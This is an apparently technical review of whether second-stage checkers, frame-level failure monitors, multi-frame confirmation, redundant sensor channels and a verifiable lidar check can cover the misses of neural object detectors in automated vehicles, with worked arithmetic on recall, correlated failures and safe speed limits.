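AUROC is highest in the row where the detector missed 95% of the unknown objects. Objects that resemble known ones more often get a wrong label, and very different ones more often get no box, which also fits the explanation from the training loss. Faster R-CNN missed similar shares, about 60%, 80% and 95%, so its proposal stage did not prevent these misses either. RT-DETR did worse in the first two rows and better in the last, where it missed about 75%.

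Many of these objects would not matter to a car, and most of the photographs do not show roads, so the percentages do not predict how many road obstacles a detector would ignore. But an OOD score attached to boxes can flag only objects that have boxes. If 95% of unknown objects have none, even a perfect score can flag only the other 5%.

### Training a detector to find unknown objects

Ilyas and colleagues measured how many unusual objects detectors find in three collections of street scenes. To find more of these objects, they gave the detector an additional class for everything unknown. They used an image generator to paint objects from a list of 90 kinds, such as vacuum cleaners and lamps, into ordinary street images. A second detector checked that each object had appeared and corrected its box. They then fine-tuned DINO-DETR, a transformer detector, on 10,702 images containing 15,604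 of these artificial objects.

| Share of unusual objects found | RoadObstacle | RoadAnomaly | LostAndFound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on known classes only | 25.5% | 60.9% | 28.7% |
| VOS | 2.9% | 39.8% | 17.3% |
| Fine-tuned with artificial objects | 85.2% | 57.3% | 64.6% |

VOS trains a detector with artificial features of unknown objects rather than images of them. It reached AUROCs of 86% to 90% on the standard benchmark but found only 16 of the 557 objects in RoadObstacle. Ilyas and colleagues explain that VOS teaches the detector to classify a box but not where to propose one.

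Removing from the list the 20 kinds of object that also occur in the tests lowered the fine-tuned detector's AP by at most 1.5 points, so it had not simply memorised the list. In RoadAnomaly, the fine-tuned detector found slightly fewer objects than the detector trained on known classes, but made 1,222 false detections instead of 6,772.

The method lowered AP on the known classes from 42.2 to 40.6 in this comparison, and rare classes such as bicycles lost the most. In LostAndFound, the detector produced 2,565 false detections while finding 1,245 objects, which could cause a lot of needless braking.

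Fine-tuning can also have the opposite effect and teach a detector to ignore unfamiliar objects. He, Wu and colleagues studied false detections by YOLO models, which they call hallucinations, in a 2025 paper that Lee and colleagues cite for its count of known objects in the unknown test sets. One way to suppress such detections is to fine-tune the model on images of lookalikes, such as zebras for horses, without giving them boxes. The training loss described above then penalizes a high "horse" score on a zebra, so the model learns to treat zebras as background. This removes the wrong label, but a car that would have braked for the "horse" may now receive no box for the zebra.

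Ilyas and colleagues' detector missed more than a third of the objects in LostAndFound, even after training with artificial objects. Flagging the missed objects would require a signal that does not depend on the detector producing a box, such as a monitor that predicts misses or a separate sensor.

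## Does a second stage that checks detections make the output safer?

A checking stage can do three things with a detector's output. It can reject boxes, which removes false detections and, by mistake, some correct ones. It can add objects the detector missed. Or it can leave the boxes unchanged and flag the whole frame as untrustworthy, in which case the vehicle has to react without information about what is wrong or where.

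### What a veto does to misses

Suppose a detector finds 99% of pedestrians, and a checker that can only veto accepts 98% of the correct boxes. Recall falls to 0.99 × 0.98, or 0.970, so the share of missed pedestrians rises from 1% to 3%. Suppose also that the detector makes 1,000 false detections for every 10,000 pedestrians, and that the checker rejects 90% of them:

| | Detector alone | With veto |
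|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found | 9,900 | 9,702 |
| Pedestrians missed | 100 | 298 |
| False detections | 1,000 | 100 |
| Precision | 90.8% | 99.0% |
| F1 score | 0.947 | 0.980 |

The second stage improves the F1 score, a common measure that combines precision and recall. But a car that brakes for the remaining boxes misses three times as many people, although it brakes needlessly far less often.

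When a checker can veto detections, recall cannot exceed the share of correct boxes it accepts. If it accepts 98%, lowering the detector's threshold until it finds 99.8% of pedestrians would still give a recall of only 0.978. For a detector that finds 99% of pedestrians, the checker would have to accept 99.9% of correct boxes to keep misses from growing by more than a tenth, so it must be more reliable than the detector. A wrong veto in one frame does little harm if the checker accepts the box in the next, but a checker that rejects a wheelchair user once may well do so in every frame.

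*Tracking Objects Through Assembly and Decomposition* (2026) tested a system that uses a vision-language model to check whether objects in a video really came apart or were put together. The check raised precision from 64.6% to 77.4% but lowered recall from 62.9% to 57.9%. That may be worthwhile for video analysis, but a braking system that lost five percentage points of recall would miss 500 more pedestrians in every 10,000.

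In some systems, a false detection is more dangerous than a missed one. An aircraft that calculates its position from a box around the runway may be safer with no box than with a wrong one, because the crew can abort the landing. A train that misses a green signal loses time, but it may pass a red signal if it detects a green one that isn't there. A veto makes sense in both cases. However, SMIRK, the YOLO-based system with an anomaly detector, uses its veto for pedestrian braking, where wrongly rejecting a box can lead to a collision.

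A stage that adds objects has the opposite effect. In *Intelligent Image Search Algorithms Fusing Visual Large Models* (2025), a detector looks for the parts of an object that a user has listed, such as a license plate. A vision-language model then looks for every listed part that the detector did not find with a score above 0.6. If such a stage recovered half of the missed pedestrians in the example, misses would fall from 100 to 50, but it would also add false detections. The stage works well for a search because the user has listed what to look for. A car would have to search the whole road in every frame, which amounts to running a second detector.

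### Is a two-stage detector already a checked one?

The second stage of Faster R-CNN can reject a proposed region as background. It also takes a new set of features from inside the proposed box, which can correct a weakness of many single-pass detectors.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) describe this weakness in *Being Aware of Localization Accuracy By Generating Predicted-IoU-Guided Quality Scores*. The kind of single-pass detector they studied scores the features around a reference box and separately predicts how to move that box. If the reference box covers only a little of a person, the network may score it as background even though the moved box fits the person well. The reverse also happens, when a badly placed box gets a high score because its reference box covered the person well.

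They corrected much of this within a single pass. Adding a prediction of each box's IoU to its score raised AP on COCO from 39.9 to 40.4. Taking the features from the moved box's position raised AP to 41.6 and reduced the speed only from 24.7 to 23.7 images per second.

In 2015, the original YOLO placed its boxes less accurately than two-stage detectors did. But Fast R-CNN, a two-stage detector, was almost three times as likely as YOLO to mistake background for an object, despite its separate classification step. These results are outdated, since single-pass detectors lead the real-time comparisons of 2026.

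Even if the second stage raises AP, it uses the same feature maps as the first stage and examines only the regions the first stage proposes. If fog has obscured a person's features, neither stage can use them. This is consistent with the tests on unfamiliar inputs, where Faster R-CNN had no clear advantage over single-pass detectors. A safety case therefore cannot count the second stage as an independent check.

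### Confirmation over several frames

Tracking software links boxes in successive frames that appear to belong to the same object. Many systems ignore an object until the tracker has confirmed it in several frames, so they reject detections that don't last long enough.

Suppose a false detection has a 1% chance of appearing at a given place in each frame. The detector finds a nearby pedestrian in 95% of frames and a distant one in 50%. If frames are independent, the chances of passing two possible rules within the first three frames are:

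| Rule | False detection | Nearby pedestrian | Distant pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected in 3 of 3 frames | 0.0001% | 85.7% | 12.5% |
| Detected in at least 2 of 3 frames | 0.03% | 99.3% | 50.0% |

Both rules remove almost all the false detections, but the strict one delays the response to distant people. On average, three detections in a row take 3.3 frames for the nearby pedestrian and 14 for the distant one. At 10 frames per second, a car at 50 km/h travels about 19 metres in 14 frames. False detections can also be correlated across frames. A life-size picture of a person on the side of a bus can pass any such rule, because the detector responds to it in every frame.

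*Moving Like a Human* (2026) adds a small verifier to a drone that follows people, which rejects tracked boxes that do not move like a person. On 4,200 frames without any people, the verifier reduced false detections per frame from 0.338 to 0.165 at a confidence threshold of 0.3, and from 0.012 to 0.004 at a threshold of 0.5. It takes less than 0.05 milliseconds per frame. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 removed far more false detections than the verifier did. Because the frames contained no people, the test could not measure how many people the drone would miss with either the verifier or the higher threshold.

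A tracker can also add objects, by keeping a pedestrian on its list through a few missed frames, but it cannot add someone the detector has never found. The tracker in the stopped-car example kept objects on its list for up to nine missed frames in a row.

The rule also has to allow for changes of class. In Tempe, a tracker that required the same label in successive frames would have restarted its count each time the system reclassified the woman. Such changes are better used as a warning. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues mention monitors that look for labels that flip and objects that suddenly vanish (*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, 2026).

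### Predicting that a frame contains a miss

A frame-level monitor is designed to recognise images in which the detector has probably missed something, even if the detector has output no boxes. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) presents one for YOLOv8, called KGFP. It compares the detector's internal features with those of DINO, a general vision model trained on unlabelled images.

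KGFP takes YOLOv8's feature maps at three scales and one list of 768 numbers from DINO that describes the whole image. Two small networks convert these into lists of 64 numbers each, e₁ and e₂. The safety score is the cosine of the angle between them:

safety score = (e₁ · e₂) / (|e₁| |e₂|)

Zimmermann and colleagues trained these networks on COCO images that contain people. An image counted as safe if YOLOv8 found every person in it and as unsafe if it missed at least one. The training pulls the two lists together for safe images and pushes them apart for unsafe ones. KGFP rejects any image with a score below a threshold of 0.843, chosen so that it would reject 5% of safe images. In the table, person recall is the share of people that YOLOv8 found in the accepted images:

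| Test images | YOLOv8, all images accepted | With KGFP | With the best of three OOD scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 64.3% | 84.5% | 65.5% |
| COCO-O, bad weather | 66.1% | 71.4% | 68.3% |
| COCO-O, average of all six forms | 29.1% | 34.2% | 32.8% |

The OOD scores hardly help on COCO because most misses there occur on images similar to the training data. KGFP does much better because it was trained on actual misses.

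But KGFP does not find any more people. Recall rises because the calculation leaves out the rejected images. Zimmermann and colleagues do not report what share of all images KGFP rejects, but the recall figures imply that the rejected images contain at least 24% of all people. YOLOv8 found 64.3% of all people and 84.5% of the people in the accepted images. Even if everyone it found was in an accepted image, those images would contain only 0.643 / 0.845, or 76%, of all people. The rejected images contain a larger share than 24% if YOLOv8 found anyone in them.

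The gains are much smaller on unfamiliar images, where a monitor would be most useful. For cartoons, person recall rose only from 13.2% to 19.3%, so YOLOv8 still missed four out of five people in the images that KGFP accepted. The paper's conclusion gives a recall of 85% for both familiar and new kinds of image, but its results support that figure only for COCO. KGFP must also run DINO on every image it checks. Zimmermann and colleagues expect this to add a significant delay, which they did not measure, and suggest checking only some frames of a video.

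### Results on roads and runways

Monitors trained on driving data have had mixed results. In *LFA*, Keser and Knoll (2026) combined features from four levels of a detector's backbone to predict whether it had missed any vehicle or person. On BDD100K, their monitor reached an AUROC of 71.6% for Faster R-CNN and 80.5% for DETR. AUROC measures how well the alarm score separates frames with a miss from frames without one.

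A monitor with a lower AUROC can do better at the operating threshold. For DETR on KITTI, one monitor had an AUROC of 91.2% but overlooked 21.0% of the frames in which DETR missed objects. A simpler monitor with an AUROC of 89.1% overlooked only 6.0%.

Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, tried to improve such predictions by using several frames. They monitored a lidar detector on nuScenes and counted a frame as bad if the detector missed any road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide ahead of the car. Using four frames instead of one raised the AUROC from 68.6% to 70.4%. To catch 95% of the 918 bad frames, the monitor also had to flag 76% of the 5,101 good ones, so it would sound an alarm in almost four out of five frames. Yatbaz and colleagues do not propose the monitor as a safety mechanism on its own.

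They also tested the detector's highest confidence score as a monitor, with a low score as the warning sign. Its AUROC was 43.6%, which is worse than guessing. Frames where the detector misses an object tend to contain more objects, so at least one of them usually gets a high score.

Dario and colleagues tested three monitors on a small YOLOv5 model that detects runways for landing aircraft. One checks whether the aircraft's position and angle are within the operational design domain. Another compares image properties, such as brightness, with the training data. The third looks for unusual values in the detector's last layer. Their test set had 2,212 artificial images with one runway each, and an image counted as wrong if it had a miss or a false detection at a required IoU of 0.7. All the figures except those in the last column are shares of the whole test set:

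| Monitors | Wrong images rejected | Wrong images accepted | Good images rejected | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Position and angle | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Detector's last layer | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors caught almost half of the wrong images, but they rejected 41% of all images, and rejecting 41% at random would have caught 41% of the wrong ones. Among the images they accepted, the error rate fell only from 20.2% to 17.7%. Some of the position monitor's rejections are justified even when the detector's box is right, because an aircraft outside the approved approach should not rely on the detector.

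On images with strong artificial noise, the detector was wrong 81.6% of the time, and the last-layer monitor caught only 4.7 of those 81.6 percentage points. The same noise that causes a detector's errors can also distort the features its monitor depends on. The image-property monitor caught every error, but only by rejecting every image.

### Vision-language models as checkers

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. It can check a detector's bounding box by answering whether the image inside shows a pedestrian. It has usually been trained on a far wider range of images than the detector, so it may recognise objects that the detector was not trained to detect.

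A second-stage check can remove many false detections. In *Fast and Reliable Open-Vocabulary Object Search with Absence Detection from Robot Memory* (2026), a robot searches its stored images for objects that a user describes. Without a visual check, it reported a match for nearly every object that was not there. When SAM3, a model that finds objects from a description, checked the matches, the robot reported one for about 22% of absent objects in one version and 8% in another. The second version also found fewer of the objects that users described in specific terms.

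Using a vision-language model to veto pedestrian boxes is riskier. In *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems*, Mahawatta Dona, Rokanas and colleagues (2026) asked three models to list the road users and traffic lights in 1,000 daytime street images. All three overlooked objects more often than they invented them. The best, GPT-4.5, overlooked 1,591 objects and invented 252. The team also had GPT-4o check whether answers from LLaVA, a smaller model, were consistent with LLaVA's other answers about the same image. GPT-4o accepted only 57 of the 690 answers that counted as correct, so a checker like that, used as a veto, would remove almost all correct detections.

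These are older models, and newer ones should do better, but distant people may remain a problem. In *When Does Supervised Training Pay Off?* (2025), YOLO found 76% of objects smaller than 32 pixels, while Gemini and GPT-4 found 42% and 44%. A checker that is worse than the detector at recognizing small objects will reject some of the detector's correct boxes. *Is It Still There?* (2026), which tests a model that checks whether a scene has changed, also reports that small objects remain hard, although its test included only 29.

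A checker can also accept errors it should reject. *INSPECT* (2026) tested models on claims about the state of an assembly task. A verifier trained for the job recognised 11 of 20 false claims, while Qwen3-VL, a general vision-language model, recognised none. *Breaking Déjà Vu* (2026) used vision-language models to check whether two photographs show the same place. Conventional checks had also accepted 99% of the false matches that the models accepted, so the models mostly failed on pairs that were already hard.

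Many of these checks are too slow for emergency braking. In the 2025 comparison, YOLO took 9 milliseconds per image and the two general models took about 300. The scene-change checker needs 2.7 seconds for about 11 candidates, and the models that listed road users took about six seconds per answer. At 50 km/h, a car travels 4 metres in 300 milliseconds and 83 metres in six seconds. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) warns that the time a monitor takes to diagnose a problem may itself cause the collision it should prevent.

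To save time, some systems run a slower second model only when a fast detector finds something relevant. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) describes a case in which the smallest YOLOv8 model missed a distant pedestrian, so the vision-language model never ran on that frame. The shop surveillance system in *Zero-Shot Retail Theft Detection via Orchestrated Vision Models* (2026) passes YOLO's boxes through a tracker and then to a vision-language model. Each step can remove false alarms, but a person YOLO misses never reaches the vision-language model.

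A vision-language model may be more useful for hazards that develop over several seconds. Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, propose running one alongside the driving software once or twice per second. It checks for situations that bounding boxes do not describe, such as traffic lights carried on a truck, and can hand control to a fail-safe system. They cut its response time from about 25 seconds to half a second, partly by storing the model's numbers less precisely. One version compressed this way did well on still images but detected only 10.6% of the hazards in video.

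*Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that checks the car's behaviour instead of its bounding boxes. A model predicts from the scene what the car should do, and the monitor compares this with what the car did. On 235 generated clips, it caught 77% of the wrong actions and flagged 12% of the right ones. A model that judged the video in one step caught 54% and flagged 7%. This kind of monitor could detect that a car is not slowing for a pedestrian it has missed, but only once the car should already have been braking.

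### What the system does when the checker objects

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of machines that act in the physical world, points out that detecting a fault does not by itself prevent harm. The vehicle also needs a response that is safe when the checker is right and tolerable when the checker is wrong.

Instead of deleting a doubtful detection, a system can brake gently while the second stage checks it, then brake hard if the check confirms the object. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h, its brakes act instantly, hard braking is 7 m/s², and the check takes one second. The car travels 14 metres after the first detection if it brakes hard at once, and 28 metres if it waits for the check before braking. Braking gently at 2 m/s² during the check reduces the 28 metres to 23. Uber's system in Tempe did not brake during its one-second delay.

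A frame-level alarm doesn't identify an object for the car to brake for. Keser and Knoll name two responses: asking a human to take over, or carrying out a minimum-risk manoeuvre such as a controlled stop. Either would be hard to tolerate if it happened often. If a monitor wrongly flagged 5% of frames, the car would spend about three minutes of every hour responding to false alarms. Waiting for several alarms in a row would reduce that time but delay the response to real alarms.

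A human may also take too long to take control. Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models on the bridge*, cite experiments on highly automated inland vessels in which operators could need more than 20 seconds to do so, even in simplified situations. They designed a system to act during that delay, following a draft international code for autonomous ships. A fast monitor alerts the operator and triggers a vision-language model, which either chooses a short, cautious manoeuvre from a set of paths that stay on open water or holds the boat's position. The operator can override the model at any time with a joystick.

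In tests on 40 harbour scenes, models that took under 10 seconds performed nearly as well at hazard understanding as slower ones. A boat in a harbour can often wait that long, but a car at 50 km/h would travel 139 metres in 10 seconds, so it needs a response that is ready before the model finishes.

The system also needs a rule for when to resume. The Waymo car that had stopped for a police officer started moving again after passing traffic blocked its view of the officer. A car that resumes as soon as a frame-level alarm clears could make a similar mistake, because a cleared alarm does not mean the road is empty. Even in the COCO images that KGFP accepted, YOLOv8 had missed 15.5% of the people.

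## Can independent channels cover each other's misses?

Besides its camera detector, a car can have a second channel, which is another sensor with its own detection software. If either channel can trigger the brakes, a pedestrian goes undetected only when both channels miss that person, so the benefit of the second channel depends on how often that happens.

### The arithmetic of joint misses

Suppose one channel misses a share m₁ of pedestrians and the other a share m₂. The share that both miss is

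P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + ρ × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the two channels always miss the same people.

If each channel misses 1% of pedestrians and the misses are independent, both channels miss 1 in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01). That would just meet the limit in the earlier invented example. A correlation of only 0.1 between the misses adds 0.1 × 0.0099, which raises the total to about 11 in 10,000. When the first channel misses someone, the chance that the second does too is about 11% instead of 1%.

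If either channel can trigger the brakes, either can also trigger them for nothing. Suppose that each channel reports an obstacle on 1% of empty stretches of road, and that these errors have the same correlation as the misses:

| Rule for braking | Misses per 10,000 pedestrians (ρ = 0 / ρ = 0.1) | False detections per 10,000 empty stretches (ρ = 0 / ρ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| One channel alone | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
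| Either of two | 1 / 11 | 199 / 189 |
| Both of two | 199 / 189 | 1 / 11 |
| At least two of three | 3 / 11–33 | 3 / 11–33 |

Requiring both channels to agree nearly doubles the misses, because an object missed by either channel goes unreported. A vote among three channels reduces both misses and false alarms. The last row gives ranges because the correlations between pairs of channels do not determine how often all three fail together.

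### Could redundancy shorten testing?

Gottschalk and colleagues examined redundancy as a way out of the enormous test volumes that direct evidence requires. If two channels are independent and the system may fail with probability p, each channel only has to stay below √p. For a limit of 1 in 10,000, that is 1 in 100. Showing it takes about 370 encounters per channel without a miss, compared with 30,000 for the system as a whole. (Each channel needs 97.5% confidence for the pair to reach 95%.)

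Their lowest estimate for perception that is safer than a human driver is 1.5 trillion labelled frames. If the channels were independent, that number would fall to 52 million with two channels and 1.5 million with three.

A slight correlation between the channels' misses removes most of this saving. If both channels rarely miss, the formula simplifies to about m² + ρm, and the second term is larger when ρ exceeds m. With a correlation of 0.01, the pair is at most about 100 times as reliable as one channel, and two channels would need 37 billion frames.

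The team would also have to show that the correlation is low enough, which takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly, or about 27,000 encounters for the limit of 1 in 10,000. Evidence about correlation comes from joint misses, and two independent channels that each miss 1% of the time would produce only about three in that many encounters.

### Separately trained networks make the same mistakes

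Gottschalk and colleagues then measured the correlation between the errors of small networks that classify images. They used handwritten letters from the EMNIST dataset and CIFAR10, a set of photographs of animals and machines. They trained pairs of networks with the same or different training images, architectures and methods of setting the starting values, and repeated each combination ten times:

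| What the two networks had in common | Correlation, letters | Correlation, photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Images, architecture and starting method | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Images only | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Architecture and starting method only | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| None of these | 0.58 | 0.65 |

Only separate training images made a clear difference. Even the networks with nothing in common made errors that were far from independent. Each got about 10% of the letters wrong, and a correlation of 0.58 between their errors means both were wrong on about 6.5%. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on about 1.1%.

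Differences in difficulty between images do not explain all of the correlation. The correlation between networks with nothing in common fell to about 0.25 on the eighth of the images where the networks' confidence was lowest, but was close to 1 on the eighth where it was highest. Wrong labels in the test set could be one reason, since two networks that classify a mislabelled letter correctly are both counted as wrong.

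Training the networks to avoid each other's mistakes helped only a little. The training penalized a network for giving a high probability to the other's wrong answer. A mild penalty raised the combined accuracy of two networks from 93.5% to almost 94.5%. A very strong penalty lowered the correlation below 0.3 but reduced the networks' average accuracy from 91% to about 72%. Five ordinary networks were all wrong on about 4% of letters, while five independent networks of the same accuracy would all be wrong on fewer than 1 in 100,000.

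Different views of the same object helped more. Gottschalk and colleagues gave each of five networks a flat picture of three-dimensional digits from a different angle. The average correlation fell to about 0.25 without any special training. Individual networks were right on only 70% to 82% of the digits, but at least one of the five was right on 97%. They estimate that channels with correlations like these would reduce the test data needed at most tenfold. They acknowledge that five views of a digit are a rough substitute for a camera, a lidar and a radar, so the result does not settle how well real sensors complement each other.

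### Camera and lidar on real roads

Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, compared a camera detector with a lidar detector on 187,544 objects from nuScenes. For each object, they recorded whether both detectors, one or neither had found it. Their figures and the formula above give the following correlations:

| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss | Both would miss if independent | Correlation |
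|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 0.16 |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% | 0.29 |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% | 0.36 |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% | 0.51 |
| All objects | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% | 0.40 |

Each sensor finds objects that the other misses. The camera alone found 16.8% of traffic cones and 13.7% of pedestrians, while the lidar alone found 24.2% of trucks. But even within 10 metres, the two missed the same object almost twice as often as independent detectors would, and the correlation between their misses rises with distance. This may matter little in town, since a car at 50 km/h can stop within about 14 metres of hard braking. At 120 km/h it needs about 80 metres, so it has to detect objects at distances where the two sensors are most likely to fail together.

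The miss rates look alarming partly because of how Cao and colleagues counted misses. A detection counts only if its IoU, measured from above, is at least 0.3. If a pedestrian's box is 0.7 metres deep, placing it 0.4 metres too far away makes it a miss, though a car could still brake for the pedestrian. The figures also describe single frames, not whole encounters. They did not test radar, measure false detections or separate the results by weather and lighting.

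### One cause, several failures

A common-cause failure occurs when one cause makes several redundant channels fail together. The cause can be the training data. If the labels leave out a kind of object, every network trained on them can learn to ignore it, whichever sensor supplies the input.

Channels can also miss the same object for different reasons. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives the example of a stationary object, which can be hard for both radar and lidar software to distinguish from the background. A child behind a parked car is hidden from every sensor with the same line of sight.

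Weather affects some combinations more than others. Low sun can blind a camera while a radar keeps measuring distances, so the radar can compensate for the camera in glare. Fog impairs both cameras and lidars, so a car with only those two could lose both at once.

Other causes lie in the software that combines the channels. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points to frozen frames and delays, which corrupt the data before the software combines it. It also warns that when an outside disturbance coincides with a worn or misaligned sensor, the fusion software may accept a false or misplaced object. In Tempe, radar and lidar both detected the pedestrian, but the software they shared kept discarding her track.

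The number of sensors is therefore a poor measure of redundancy. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) calls the usual arrangement incomplete redundancy because each sensor covers only part of the task. It recommends judging the arrangement by the failure conditions it covers. For example, a lidar can confirm that something is in the road, but it cannot check the colour of a traffic light.

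A single network that takes in both camera and lidar data is one channel, so it needs direct testing like any other. Fusion can still make detection more robust. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) found in *COMMIT* that, in simulation, fused detectors handled turned or shifted vehicles better than single-sensor detectors, though they remained vulnerable.

### A vote between camera, radar and lidar

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* also describes how a car on the market, a BMW with Personal Pilot L3, is supposed to use redundancy. Personal Pilot L3 is a Level 3 system, which means it drives the car by itself in certain conditions but can ask the driver to take over.

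The framework's main example is a vehicle that has stopped partly in the lane. The car ahead steers around it, and the automated car suddenly has to react. The example assumes one such encounter every 50 hours, a severe injury in 1 out of 10 collisions, and a limit of one severe injury in a billion hours. To meet that limit, the system must fail in at most 1 out of 2 million encounters, a rate far too low to confirm by direct testing.

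The proposed solution is a vote among radar, camera and lidar channels. Each channel tracks objects and checks the safe distance, and the car makes an emergency stop if at least two request it. If the channels were independent, each could be allowed to fail in about 1 in 2,450 encounters. With a correlation of 0.01 between each pair, that limit would tighten to between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 60,000, depending on how often all three fail together.

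In BMW's system, the normal driving software plans a path using combined data from all the sensors. If at least two of the single-sensor channels find that the car is violating a safety limit, the system switches to a safe fallback path.

The developer claims that the design makes these channels independent. To support this claim, the framework requires separately collected training data for each channel and a check of the training tools for errors. According to the framework, using different sensors reduces common causes of failure but does not eliminate them. It recommends measuring each channel separately for each type of situation and modelling the remaining dependencies. The letter experiments suggest that separate training data alone would not be enough to make the channels independent.

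### A channel that does not need to recognise objects

After surveying fatal crashes, Bansal and colleagues proposed Perception Simplex, a design that adds a channel with no neural network. This channel does not learn from labelled examples, so gaps in those examples cannot cause it to miss objects.

The design starts from the information a car needs to avoid a collision. The car must stay out of all occupied space, so it does not need to identify the obstacles or determine where one ends and the next begins. It needs the distance to the nearest part of each obstacle and the line on the road that it must not cross. Underestimating the distance only makes the ride less comfortable, but overestimating it can cause a crash, so overestimates need a strict limit.

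An object's class still helps to predict where it will move. Perception Simplex instead accounts for everywhere the object could go before the car can stop. This is more cautious, but changes of class like those in Tempe could not disrupt it.

To find obstacles, the channel uses Depth Clustering, an existing lidar algorithm. A lidar sends out a stack of beams at different angles, and the algorithm compares the points where neighbouring beams land. For two such points, it calculates the slope of the line between them:

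α = arctan(difference in height / difference in horizontal distance)

The slope angle α is 0° between two points on flat ground and 90° between two points on an upright surface. If the slope changes by more than 10° from one pair of points to the next, the algorithm classifies the beam as having hit an obstacle.

*Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that the algorithm always detects the change in slope at an upright obstacle if at least two beams hit the obstacle. The slope goes from 0° on the ground to an intermediate value between the last ground point and the first obstacle point, then to 90° on the obstacle. At least one of these two steps must be 45° or more, which is large enough for the algorithm to detect.

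The beam spacing therefore sets a minimum obstacle height. Beams 0.3° apart are about 26 cm apart at 50 metres, so at least two will hit any upright obstacle at least 52 cm tall. For the main lidar in Waymo's public dataset, the calculated minimum stays below 50 cm out to 75 metres. The obstacle must also be about 18 cm wide at that distance. A person in a wheelchair exceeds both limits, whether or not the training images included wheelchairs.

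### From detection range to a speed limit

A guaranteed detection range makes it possible to calculate a maximum safe speed. A car at speed v travels a distance vL before its software reacts, where L is the delay, and then v²/(2a) while braking at a rate a. If it must stop within a distance D, the maximum speed is

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL.

Bansal and colleagues used braking of 7.5 m/s², a delay of 0.01 seconds and an obstacle 75 cm tall, the rear of a saloon car. For their simulated lidar, this gave a speed of 17.71 m/s, or 64 km/h. That speed implies a stopping distance of only about 21 metres, although the lidar has a range of 100 metres. Beyond that distance, its 32 widely spaced beams may miss the obstacle.

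The delay is optimistic. The slowest measured runs of the check's two parts add up to 0.048 seconds, but using that figure would lower the limit only to about 17.4 m/s.

In normal operation, the learned detector and its planning software drive the car, and the check holds the speed below the limit. The check also compares the obstacles it finds with the detector's output, and it brakes if the detector has missed one that the car could hit before stopping. Once the detector reports the obstacle, the check releases the brakes, even if the planning software then drives into it. The planning software might hit a deer to avoid a worse collision, and the check cannot judge that choice. It therefore protects only against missed obstacles, not bad plans.

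### Results on recorded and simulated drives

Bansal and colleagues tested the lidar algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's dataset. Of the 98,224 labelled obstacles, 7,565 were far enough away for the algorithm to cover and posed a risk of collision. It detected 7,402 of these by the automatic criteria. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and concluded that the algorithm had missed none of them. They attributed 153 to labels that were too large or in the wrong place, and 10 to the algorithm splitting one vehicle into several detections.

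This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than a count of 7,565 would suggest, because only the 16 scenes are independent of each other. With no misses in those scenes, we can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 17% of such scenes would contain a miss. The result also depends on the researchers' own judgement of the 163 doubtful cases.

They then ran 2,400 simulations in which a car approached a stopped vehicle at 5 to 40 m/s, starting 10 to 100 metres away. In a third of the runs, they deleted the stopped vehicle from the learned detector's output. Below 17.71 m/s, the outcomes matched those of a car that braked from the first moment, so the missed detection caused no additional collisions. Cars that started too close to stop crashed either way. Above that speed, the check prevented some collisions, but fewer than immediate braking did.

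### Conditions for the guarantee

The speed limit guarantees only that the car will avoid obstacles that are stationary or moving away from it. It does not protect a pedestrian who steps out within the stopping distance, and the same is true with any sensor.

The obstacle also has to be tall enough. The calculation needs a minimum height, which Bansal and colleagues expect regulators to set. A person lying on the road may be only about 25 cm high, so covering that case would require a lower speed or a lidar with more closely spaced beams.

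The main lidar's guarantee holds only if its lowest beam hits the ground in front of the obstacle. On the Waymo cars that beam lands 6.7 metres away, so the guarantee does not cover anything closer, and the test left out more than 5,000 obstacles for this reason. Additional lidars near the bumper could fill the gap. The simplest proof also assumes flat ground, but Bansal and colleagues extended it to slopes, leaning surfaces, raised obstacles and small measurement errors, each with its own conditions.

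Every beam that hits something solid must also return a signal. Very dark, reflective or transparent surfaces can prevent this, as can smoke, dust and rain. As a rule of thumb, Bansal and colleagues estimate that haze cuts a lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog cuts it to a hundredth. The simulated lidar's range would be 10 metres in haze, which lowers the speed limit to about 44 km/h, and 1 metre in dense fog. Its lowest beam reaches the ground at 3.9 metres, so the algorithm could not work in dense fog at any speed. The car would have to detect the fog and stop in time, which requires another monitor.

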